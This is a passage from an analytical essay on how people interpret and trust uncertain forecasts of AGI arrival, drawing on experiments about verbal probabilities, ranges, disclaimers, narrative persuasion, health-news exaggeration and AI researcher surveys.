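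The invented forecaster in section 1 gave her most likely year a 20% chance. If readers treat dates as these participants treated costs, they may think "the most likely year is 2028" means a chance well over half. Writing "2028 is the most likely single year, at 20%" should help, though the result with the printed percentages suggests that some readers will ignore the number.

Phrases with the same probability can also lead people to different decisions. Teigen's review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants advised Marianne, who was considering a controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of them recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help. People take both phrases to mean a probability of around 30 to 35%. Among participants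 who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. The wording an author chooses for a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2028 can therefore make the same forecast sound like a reason to act or a reason to wait.

### What readers see inside a range

Most ranges don't show which of the values inside them are likelier. In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found across three studies that people differ substantially in how they picture the probabilities within a range. Teigen's review concludes that people often treat every value inside it as equally likely. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that highly numerate people made more accurate estimates overall but were more inclined to assume a roughly flat distribution.

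A reader who assumes that every year in an interval is equally likely would badly misread an AGI forecast. The 80% interval in section 1 runs from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2048, so spreading the 80% evenly gives just under 4% a year. The reader would then give 2028 a 4% chance instead of 20%, and would put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at about 22% instead of 55%. Assuming that the middle of the range is most likely would distort this forecast even more, though it works well for many statistics, because the middle is in 2038, which has a 2% chance in the table. A forecaster who publishes only her interval can therefore make early AGI seem much less likely than she thinks it is, and she can avoid this by also giving the median.

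Ranges also leave room for wishful thinking. *Seeing what you want to see* reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected how they pictured the distribution inside an ambiguous range. The effect held after the researchers accounted for numeracy and reasoning ability, but weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear. These results give some experimental support to Ord's fear that ministers will pick whichever date suits them from a wide range. They also suggest that saying how the probability is distributed would partly remedy the problem.

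When readers judge a forecast afterwards, they still pay little attention to how far the outcome was from the central estimate. In four experiments on floods and volcanic eruptions, *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) found that people counted a forecast as accurate if the outcome fell anywhere in the range, including on its edge. They rated forecasts much lower when the outcome fell just outside the range, and according to Teigen's review, the level of confidence attached to the range made no difference. By this standard, a forecaster whose 80% interval starts in 2027 and includes 2045 would be judged accurate if AGI arrived in 2045 and wrong if it arrived in 2026, although she expected to miss one time in five.

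People also disagree about whether a wide range expresses more confidence or less. A wider range is more likely to contain the outcome, but Teigen cites studies in which people who were less good with numbers associated narrow ranges with high probabilities. In research on temperature projections, participants said that wide ranges conveyed more uncertainty, yet most of them also judged wide ranges more certain to be correct. Both answers are reasonable, because "certain" can describe how much the forecaster knows or how likely the range is to be correct.

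Software developers who estimated how long tasks would take gave equally wide ranges whether researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. Readers may therefore learn little from the label "80% interval" if the forecaster has never checked how often her intervals contain the outcome.

### Trust in numbers and in their sources

Scientists and officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000")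 or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were the average ratings:

| What came with the estimate | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| A range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| A verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly reducing trust in it, but the verbal statement clearly reduced trust. The researchers report these effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Across the four online experiments, a range with an estimate lowered trust in the number by 0.15, and an explicit verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 71% of people who saw only the estimate trusted the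 number more than the average reader of the verbal statement did, compared with 56% for the range. Trust in the source hardly changed with a range (0.03) and fell slightly with a verbal statement (0.21).

The verbal statement also gave readers less information. Those who saw the range knew that the unemployment figure was unlikely to be off by more than about 5%, while those who read "somewhat higher or lower" had to guess. They may have sensibly trusted the statement less because it was vague, rather than because it admitted uncertainty, though the second experiment counts against this explanation. In that experiment, neither the width of the range nor the choice between "slightly" and "a lot" higher or lower significantly affected how uncertain people thought the number was.

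Small differences in format also affected trust. The third experiment used a news story about unemployment falling by 116,000. Printing a range after that figure did not significantly reduce readers' trust in the numbers, but printing the range without the figure did, and so did "±99,000". The word "estimated" on its own had no effect on trust because readers didn't notice any uncertainty. Writing "an estimated 2028" therefore probably doesn't warn readers that a forecast is uncertain.

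In the fourth experiment, about migration to the UK, people who were hostile to immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the statement of uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. *Seeing what you want to see* found that worldviews did matter. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the studies measured different things. A person's politics may affect which part of a range she believes without affecting whether she trusts the people who published it.

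The main result has held up outside the original setting. Among 1,531 BBC readers, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but didn't affect trust in it or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source. Several researchers worked on both papers, so this large replication isn't independent.

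Unlike AGI forecasts, the experiments above concerned facts about the past or present. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) tested predictions of sea-level rise on a representative sample of Americans. Some read only the most likely rise, others also read a worst case, and others read both a best and a worst case. Giving both ends of the range increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of what they said, but giving only the worst case did not. This should concern AI forecasters, since "as early as 2026" also gives only one end of a range.

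*Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, the researchers' own account of the work, reports that the benefit of the two-sided range disappeared when the scientists also said that storm surges could cause damage nobody can foresee. Howe suggested to Stanford News (2019) that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming people with the kind that can't be quantified. That may be reasonable for sea level, where storm surges add to a fairly well-understood process. Someone forecasting AI breakthroughs can't follow this advice so easily, because the part of her uncertainty that she can't quantify may be the largest. If she leaves it out, readers may trust her more than they should.

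Howe and colleagues found that a range increased trust, while van der Bles and colleagues found no change or a slight fall. The difference in topic probably explains this. Someone who thought the government simply counts the unemployed learns from a range that the figure is less certain than she assumed, and van der Bles and colleagues say it is reasonable for her to trust it less. Most people already realize that scientists can't know the sea level decades from now, so a single number makes them suspicious. Teigen cites research on weather forecasts and climate projections in which people trusted single numbers less than ranges. AGI forecasts are more like these than like unemployment figures, so a range should do little to reduce trust in a forecaster and may increase it.

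The wording of the question can also reverse a result. In an early experiment by Teigen, people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider range that contained it. When he asked a similar group which they were more sceptical about, they also chose the precise estimate. Precision made the estimate stand out under either question, so a single study showing that readers "prefer" precise forecasts is weak evidence.

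*Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) cites a broader 2020 review by Gustafson and Rice for the general finding that uncertainty around an estimate affects how people see information and use it in decisions. This finding does not show whether a particular statement helps or harms. There is less evidence about indirect uncertainty, such as "I only half trust this model". This is the kind of doubt AI forecasters express most often, but Van der Bles and colleagues did not test it and recommend that others do.

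### Confident advisers and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice, predicted an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advisers who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most people who chose directly between advisers leaned towards the one whose advice included uncertainty. The one exception was "probably", which people disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

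In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then tested whether people act on such advice. They ran 12 studies, ten of them about sport, with 17,615 participants. A football fan might predict the total points in a game, then learn that a statistical model's best prediction was 45. Half the fans also learned that the model gave a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. They all then chose whether to submit their own number or the model's, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. In all but one of the studies, people chose the advice at least slightly more often when it came with an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant. It made no difference whether the interval was 75% or 95%.

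In two of the studies, the researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, using the formula

(final prediction − first prediction) ÷ (advice − first prediction).

For example, someone who first guesses 2060 for AGI, hears an expert say 2030 and settles on 2045 has moved halfway and scores 0.5. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that intervals may be persuasive because people can check their own guesses against them. A fan who guessed 70 points sees that this is outside the model's range and abandons the guess. This would work less well for AGI, because an interval from 2027 to after 2050 already contains most people's guesses and gives them little reason to change their minds.

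These results seem to contradict older research showing that people prefer confident advisers. Gaertig and Simmons cite studies in which people assumed that confident advisers knew more or chose advisers who gave more precise estimates. Separating the adviser's manner from the content of the advice resolves much of the conflict. An adviser who says "I'm not sure, but maybe 45" sounds ignorant, while one who says "There is a 75% chance of 30 to 60" admits as much uncertainty about the game but sounds as if she knows the subject. The preference for precise estimates is harder to explain this way, because precision is part of the content.

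Teigen's review similarly reports that people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain". This suggests that readers would trust an AI forecaster more for writing "the date is very uncertain, and I put the chance by 2028 at 30%" than "I'm really not sure, but maybe 2028". The first is also more informative, so here the forecaster can be persuasive and honest with the same wording.

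A forecaster whose 30% could easily be 15% next year ought to say so, but this may make her sound unsure, and a rival who states 30% flatly may seem more expert. In the research that Gaertig and Simmons cite, people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they couldn't easily find out who had been right. According to Teigen, confidence backfires once people learn how accurate the advisers were. Football fans can check a prediction the same evening, but people choosing between AGI forecasters may have to wait decades, and until then the overconfident forecaster may keep her advantage. Publishing short-term forecasts that others can score is one of the few ways a careful forecaster can reduce that advantage.

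### Applying these results to AGI forecasts

Most of these experiments involved much less uncertainty than forecasts of AGI do. The BBC's range for unemployment was 3.7% to 4.1%, and the model's range for a football game was 30 to 60 points. Kokotajlo's interval for AGI spanned more than two decades, and AGI may never arrive. The closest comparison to an AGI forecast is the news story about the fall in unemployment, which gave a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Showing that range next to the estimate did not significantly reduce trust, which is mildly encouraging. But the range still had two definite ends, and readers knew what unemployment was.

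The participants also had an easier task than most readers of AI forecasts. They answered questions within minutes of reading the researchers' exact words. People often learn of an AGI forecast from a journalist's summary, and may remember only the year by the time they make a decision. Misreadings are therefore probably more common outside these experiments, although the stakes might lead some people to read more carefully.

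The findings on which statements of uncertainty people misread are more likely to apply to AGI forecasts than the findings on trust. Readers in every country tested disagreed about what "likely" means, and a forecast being about AI should not change that. Trust, however, depended on the topic and on what people expected could be known. To measure either for AGI, researchers could show different readers different summaries of the same distribution (its modal year, its median, its 80% interval, or "27% by the end of 2028") and ask all of them how likely they think AGI is by the end of 2028.

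## Experiments on disclaimers attached to vivid predictions

During the debate over *AI 2027*, one commenter complained that writers in these arguments always include about a dozen caveats, and readers ignore all of them and then accuse the writers of claiming to be rigorous. Another commenter replied that what readers ignore depends on how the writers present it.

No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI timeline forecast with and without a disclaimer. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on AI forecasts with different dates, on stories, on investment advertisements and on science news. On the whole, it favours the second commenter. General warnings usually had little effect, but a warning that contradicted the conclusion readers were about to draw was much more effective.

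### A nearer date did not cause more alarm

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about "transformative AI" that would threaten jobs. They randomly assigned three groups to read that it would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each text described experts predicting that machines could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, rated how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

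The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that forecasts with shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no more support for the policies.

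Only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. The researchers suggest that people may have found a distant date more credible. This could be right, but the result is weak evidence for it, because all three groups could have reacted in much the same way even though only one passed the significance threshold. The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, which is usually enough to detect a difference between two groups of 0.16 or more on the *d* scale used in section 5. In the experiments described there, adding a range lowered trust in a number by about that much.

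Menon and Zhang varied the date rather than a disclaimer, so their results bear on disclaimers only indirectly. They suggest that an early year alone does not frighten readers. Someone who doesn't believe "2026" can dismiss it without a disclaimer. However, the researchers did not test how credible people found the experts, and a short text about job losses is much less gripping than a long scenario in which AIs deceive their makers.

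*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. One was a passage from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of the near future of AI, which the paper describes as vivid and emotionally resonant. However, the survey compared different arguments, not the same argument with different disclaimers.

### Why detail is convincing

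A scenario becomes less probable with every detail its author adds, but it can seem more probable to readers. In July 1982, two psychologists tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes it. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. (These are geometric averages, which prevent a few very high answers from dominating.)

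Students made the same error about disasters. They gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

The added event is convincing because it explains the other one. Few people can imagine why two superpowers would break off relations, but a break after an invasion seems natural. The psychologists suspected that people estimate how likely the break would be *if* the invasion happened, then don't lower that estimate enough to account for the chance that there is no invasion. Another of their experiments supports the idea that the connection matters. Of 115 students, 58% thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question was instead about one man having had a heart attack and another, unrelated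 man being over 55, the share fell to 29%.

Other psychologists have argued that some of these answers are not errors, because people may not understand "probable" in the mathematical sense. Asking how many people out of a group fit each description, instead of asking for probabilities, largely removes the effect. The forecasters in Istanbul can also be defended, because each saw only one version of the question, and those who judged the suspension alone may never have thought of an invasion.

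The second defence suggests that a scenario can inform and mislead readers at the same time. Someone who has never considered that AI might speed up AI research may reasonably raise her probability of early AGI after reading *AI 2027*. But she makes a mistake if she forgets the less interesting ways progress could be slow, such as several things taking longer than expected, which may describe more of the possible futures.

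An author could try to prevent the error by explaining it. The same psychologists tried this with their best-known problem, which describes a woman called Linda who sounds like a political activist. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The researchers then asked other students to choose between two arguments: that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, or that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. Only 35% preferred the first argument, which is correct. In a similar problem about rolls of a die, 76% preferred the equivalent argument.

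The same argument persuaded people when the problem was about dice, but not when it was about a character sketch of Linda. This is discouraging for an author who wants to write "remember that each extra step makes this story less likely" at the top of a scenario. Asking people to bet worked somewhat better. When students were asked which statement about Linda they would bet on, the share who chose the less likely one fell to 56%.

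### A probability beside a frightening story

A more direct approach is to print the probability of the event next to the story. US intelligence reports that warn of a possible attack usually consist of a narrative with few or no numbers. Dieckmann (2007), in *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, gave people simulated reports of terrorist plots that combined a summary of the evidence with a stated probability and an estimate of the harm. People found the reports with numbers more useful than those with only a narrative, but the narrative affected their judgments of how likely the attack was more than the stated probability did.

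Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009), in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers*, found that more numerate people made more use of the stated probability, while less numerate people relied more on the narrative. Slides from the research institute Decision Research describe an experiment from this work with 58 people, nearly all of them graduate students. They read three forecasts of an attack that could at worst cause 1,000 deaths and injuries, with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10%. The less numerate participants' judgements of likelihood hardly changed with the stated probability, even though a 10% chance of an attack implies ten times as much expected harm as a 1% chance.

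This is probably the closest existing test of how readers respond when an author puts "27% by the end of 2028" beside a scenario. Some readers will use the number, and others will mostly go by how convincing the story is. The sample was small and the attacks were fictional, but the participants were well educated, so a general audience might well do worse.

The number still helped when a forecast included a narrative, and Dieckmann and colleagues found that people made better use of a percentage than of a frequency (such as "10 in 100") or a verbal expression. Frequencies reduce errors in the Linda problem because counting people makes it easy to see that one group lies inside another, whereas a reader of an attack forecast only has to notice how large a number is. An author who wants to show that a scenario is less likely than its ending might therefore use counts ("of 100 futures like this,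 AGI arrives by 2028 in 27, and this story happens in fewer than one"), but should give the forecast itself as a percentage.

### Labelling a story as fiction

Scenario writers often say that their story is only one possibility, which is true and sounds like a strong disclaimer. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, tested something similar by telling some readers that a story was fact and others that it was fiction. Their main story, "Murder at the Mall", was adapted from a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabbed a little girl to death. Readers rated how absorbed they had been, including how easily they could picture the events, and then answered questions about beliefs implied by the story.

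Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs more in line with the story, and in another experiment they found fewer false notes in it. The label generally didn't affect how absorbed people were or what they believed afterwards, but telling them to read in a less absorbed way weakened the story's effect. This last result counts against the explanation that people who already agreed with the story simply enjoyed it more.

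In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Maleckar tested a harsher label, "fake". They introduced a story to 186 people as non-fiction, fiction or fake, and compared the results with those for an unrelated story. The story was persuasive under all three labels, but less so as a fake than as fiction, apparently because readers became less absorbed in a story they thought was fake. People who enjoy thinking hard also distinguished more between the non-fiction and the fake.

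Readers can respond this way without being gullible. The label "fiction" means that these particular events didn't happen, but it doesn't indicate whether such events are common. A novel about a bank run can teach a reader something true about banks. The label "scenario" has the same weakness. It indicates that the author doesn't expect these exact events, but not whether she expects superintelligence in 2027 or 2047, so a reader who fully accepts the label may still come away with the wrong date.

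Calling a forecast a story could make readers less critical. In *Fact versus fiction labeling*, Green, Garst and colleagues (2006) gave 392 students a speech, telling some that it was real and others that it came from a drama. Students who thought it was real appeared to scrutinise it more closely, but it was about equally persuasive in both groups. The result may be a poor guide to scenarios, because the study used a speech and not a narrative. Still, an author who writes "this is only a story" to encourage doubt cannot assume that the label will make readers check her reasoning.

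Corrections that come after a story may also fail to undo its influence. Green and Donahue (2011), in *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception*, studied people who read a story as fact and later learned that it was false. As the title indicates, the story's influence persisted. According to a summary of the work, readers who discover a deception may want to correct their beliefs but be unable to. An absorbed reader may have trouble working out which of her opinions came from the story. This matters for a note like the one added to *AI 2027* seven months after publication, although that note corrected a misreading and did not withdraw the story.

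### What the warning has to contradict

American regulators require investment funds that advertise their past returns to warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, compared advertisements with and without this warning. The warning had no effect on people's willingness to invest or on the returns they expected. A stronger warning that high returns generally don't persist was much more effective.

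The standard warning fails because it rules out guaranteed high returns, which hardly anyone expected. An investor can accept this and still expect the fund to do well. The stronger warning contradicts her actual belief that a fund that did well last year will probably do well next year.

The same distinction applies to disclaimers on AI forecasts. "We can't be certain that AGI will arrive in 2027" resembles the standard warning, since few readers believed that the authors were certain. "We think AGI will probably *not* arrive in 2027" resembles the stronger one. *AI 2027* could truthfully have included the second sentence, because its authors' medians were later than 2027. Readers would probably have noticed it, since it would have looked odd under that title.

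General disclaimers also had little effect in experiments on AI chatbots. In a preregistered experiment, 508 people judged a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, with or without a disclaimer saying that its training data were uncertain. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, and their existing attitudes mattered more.

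*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also reports that disclaimers on AI answers were ineffective, even though its 52 respondents were mostly young, highly educated and comfortable with technology. The cause is unclear because the study did not measure whether people had read the disclaimers. Moving a disclaimer would help if people don't notice it, and rewriting it would help if they notice it but learn nothing. Neither change would necessarily help if they learn something and disregard it.

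### Remembering the forecast and forgetting the disclaimer

Most of these experiments tested people soon after they finished reading. A disclaimer that works at first may no longer work a month later, because readers can forget it before they forget the forecast. Psychologists call one version of this the sleeper effect.

Suppose two people each give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028. One reads a persuasive scenario and moves to 40%. The other reads the same scenario with a strong disclaimer and moves only to 20%. A month later the first reader has forgotten some of the arguments and slipped back to 32%. The second has forgotten some of the arguments too, but has forgotten more of the disclaimer, and has risen to 27%. The disclaimer once made a difference of 20 points, and now it makes a difference of five. (The numbers are invented.)

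Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the available experiments to see when persuasion increases over time. Each message came with a reason to doubt it, such as a non-credible source. People became more persuaded over time when both the message and the reason for doubt had made a strong impression at first. The increase was also larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for doubt after reading it.

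Order matters because a reader who sees the warning first can argue with the message as she reads, so her doubts become part of what she remembers about it. If the warning comes at the end, she has already taken in the arguments and has to attach a separate correction to them. On this evidence, a foreword is a better place for a disclaimer than an afterword or an appendix.

Because a sleeper effect requires a strong initial impression, a disclaimer that nobody notices can't produce one; it has no influence to wear off. The readers most likely to become more persuaded over time are therefore those who carefully read a well-argued scenario with a prominent warning. This doesn't justify a weaker warning, because the second reader in the example is never more persuaded than the first, but it does suggest repeating the warning whenever the forecast is mentioned again.

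These experiments mostly gave people reasons to distrust a source, which is different from an author qualifying a forecast with a probability. "27% by the end of 2028" may be harder to separate from the forecast, because not much of the forecast is left without the 27%. But people could easily remember "2028" and forget the percentage. These experiments can't show which is more common.

### Caveats on the way to the news

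A disclaimer also has to reach the public, and the newspaper reports on *AI 2027* in section 2 showed that some don't. The best place to find evidence of how often this happens is health research, where universities issue thousands of press releases that researchers can compare with the original papers and the resulting news.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities and 668 news stories based on them. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went beyond the advice in the journal article, claims of cause and effect that the research didn't support, and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals.

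| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but they mostly repeated what the universities had sent them. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since scientists who exaggerate in press releases may also exaggerate in interviews. The study still gives forecasters a reason not to blame the press for all the certainty in its headlines, as does Anthropic's "we expect," which came from the company's own web page.

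Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine press offices and 312 press releases. They changed the headlines and main claims of some releases to match the strength of the evidence, so that correlations were no longer presented as causes. They added an explicit caveat about cause and effect to others. Some releases got both changes and some got neither.

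About 20% of news stories included a caveat when the press release had one, and almost none did otherwise. Cautious claims were passed on more often, with about 60% of headlines matching the evidence when the press release did, compared with 32% otherwise. These figures group the press releases by their final wording. The differences were much smaller when the researchers grouped the releases by the version randomly assigned, partly because press offices did not always keep the changes. For caveats, the rates were then 15% and 10%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The larger figures are therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than readers might expect from a trial.

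Still, forecasters can plausibly make their uncertainty harder to leave out by stating it in the prediction itself. A journalist with limited space can cut a sentence that begins "However, the researchers caution" without changing anything else in the story, but cutting the caution out of a headline would change the headline's claim. For example, the uncertainty in "a one in four chance of AGI by 2028" is harder to cut than a paragraph of caveats added to "AGI in 2028".

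The trial found no evidence that cautious headlines or added caveats made the media less likely to report the research, so forecasters may have less reason to worry that a cautious announcement will get no coverage. Readers don't seem to mind caveats either. In experiments with news stories, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) found that caveats led readers to see the science as less settled without lowering their interest.

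The trial's findings on health news may not apply to AI news. A study of coffee and blood pressure is moderately interesting whether or not coffee is the cause, and newspapers need a steady supply of such stories. Much of the appeal of "AI could end humanity in 2027" comes from the date, so a journalist might lose interest if the announcement said "probably later". Supporters of the *AI 2027* title believed something similar about the public's attention, and the trial's results don't show that they were wrong.

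### Position, specificity and strength

Researchers tested the strength of a disclaimer most directly in the experiment with fund advertisements, but the stronger warning was also more specific, because it told investors what usually happens to high returns. The experiment therefore can't show whether an emphatic but vague warning ("This forecast is EXTREMELY uncertain") would have worked as well. The vague chatbot disclaimer failed, which gives some reason to doubt it, but that disclaimer wasn't emphatic.

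The best evidence that specific disclaimers work better is the finding that, when a narrative is present, people use a percentage better than a verbal probability. *The Transparency Trap* recommends comparing fixed disclaimers with warnings about particular claims, and testing whether people stop noticing a disclaimer after seeing it many times. Both suggestions apply to forecasts. *AI 2027* had a general foreword and a more specific warning just before the story reached 2027, and an experiment could easily show readers one, both or neither.

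A comparison across many experiments favours putting the warning before the message, and the press-release trial favours putting the caution inside the main claim. None of this work varied the title of a scenario. The commenter who defended readers at the start of this section thought that uncertainty would be harder to ignore if the scenario's title were "AI 2027–2047". He added that even this would understate the uncertainty, because the two main forecasters' 80% intervals for superintelligence each cover more than a century.

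## Expert surveys and graded forecasts

Surveys help readers decide how much to trust a timeline forecast, because they show how far experts agree and whether their answers stay consistent when the question is asked differently. Forecasts that can already be checked against outcomes would be better evidence, but so far these are mostly about test scores, company revenue and similar measures.

### Tasks and occupations

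In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading journals and conferences. Of these, 1,714 forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 forecast the arrival of "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anybody would adopt it.

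These sound like nearly the same event, since it is hard to see what occupation would be left for humans once machines could do every task. But the combined forecasts were decades apart:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same kind of gap in the first survey in the series, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. They estimated a 50% chance of automating every task within about 45 years, but every occupation only within 122 years.

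Grace and colleagues say they do not know why answers to the tasks and occupations questions differ, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. For the occupations question, respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make full automation seem further off than the abstract phrase "every task" does. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or have ignored the instruction about adoption.

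AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no single researcher need have contradicted herself, but the two groups should have held much the same views on average. Either they understood the questions to be about quite different events, or at least one of the dates is a product of the wording. The survey's specific tasks show a smaller oddity of the same kind. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by 2050, three years after the survey's date for machines being better than humans at everything.

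People who quote the survey tend to miss this. A reader on one forum objected to a review of AI forecasts that gave 2047 as the survey's date for human-level AI but left out 2116, its date for full automation. Sarma and colleagues quote both dates, but they explain the later one by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That may be what respondents had in mind, but the survey's wording expressly excluded deployment.

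### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely the same milestone, with the same definition, was by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the first group reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group reached it after 34 years, in 2057.

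The earlier surveys found the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question produces more accurate answers, so they give the two equal weight. The published 2047 is a compromise between two groups who gave noticeably different answers. An individual forecaster presumably has the same problem, so her "30% by 2028" may depend partly on whether she started from the probability or the year.

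The way the researchers combine answers hides a different kind of disagreement. They fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then average the curves. If one respondent gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the chance is close to even. The band around the 2023 average is narrower than the one for 2022, but only because more people took part, which made the estimate of the average more precise. Individual forecasts still varied widely.

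The long-range dates were also much less stable than the short-range ones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. The dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys, so it is reasonable that people changed their minds. But because the dates for specific tasks moved so much less, the 2022 date for every task probably had little basis.

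### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts published the fourth survey in the series in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% date for every task had moved to 2042, and the date for every occupation to 2098. The gap has narrowed but is still 56 years.

Researchers filled in this survey in December 2024, 21 months before the results came out. A statement in late 2026 that "AI researchers now expect 2042" would therefore describe what they expected before the progress of 2025 and 2026. In the year before the survey, their forecast had shifted to a date five years sooner, and we can't tell from this survey whether it has shifted again.

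The sample has limits too. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of people answered. After the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names. This doesn't obviously make the survey worse, since company staff see unreleased models but also have the incentives described in section 3.

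A much smaller survey shows how much the answer can depend on the definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them said that AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Someone could believe that today's AI meets this definition and also that machines will not do *every* task better and more cheaply before 2042. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about researchers in general, and respondents chose a period without giving it a probability, so these are best guesses in the sense of section 1.

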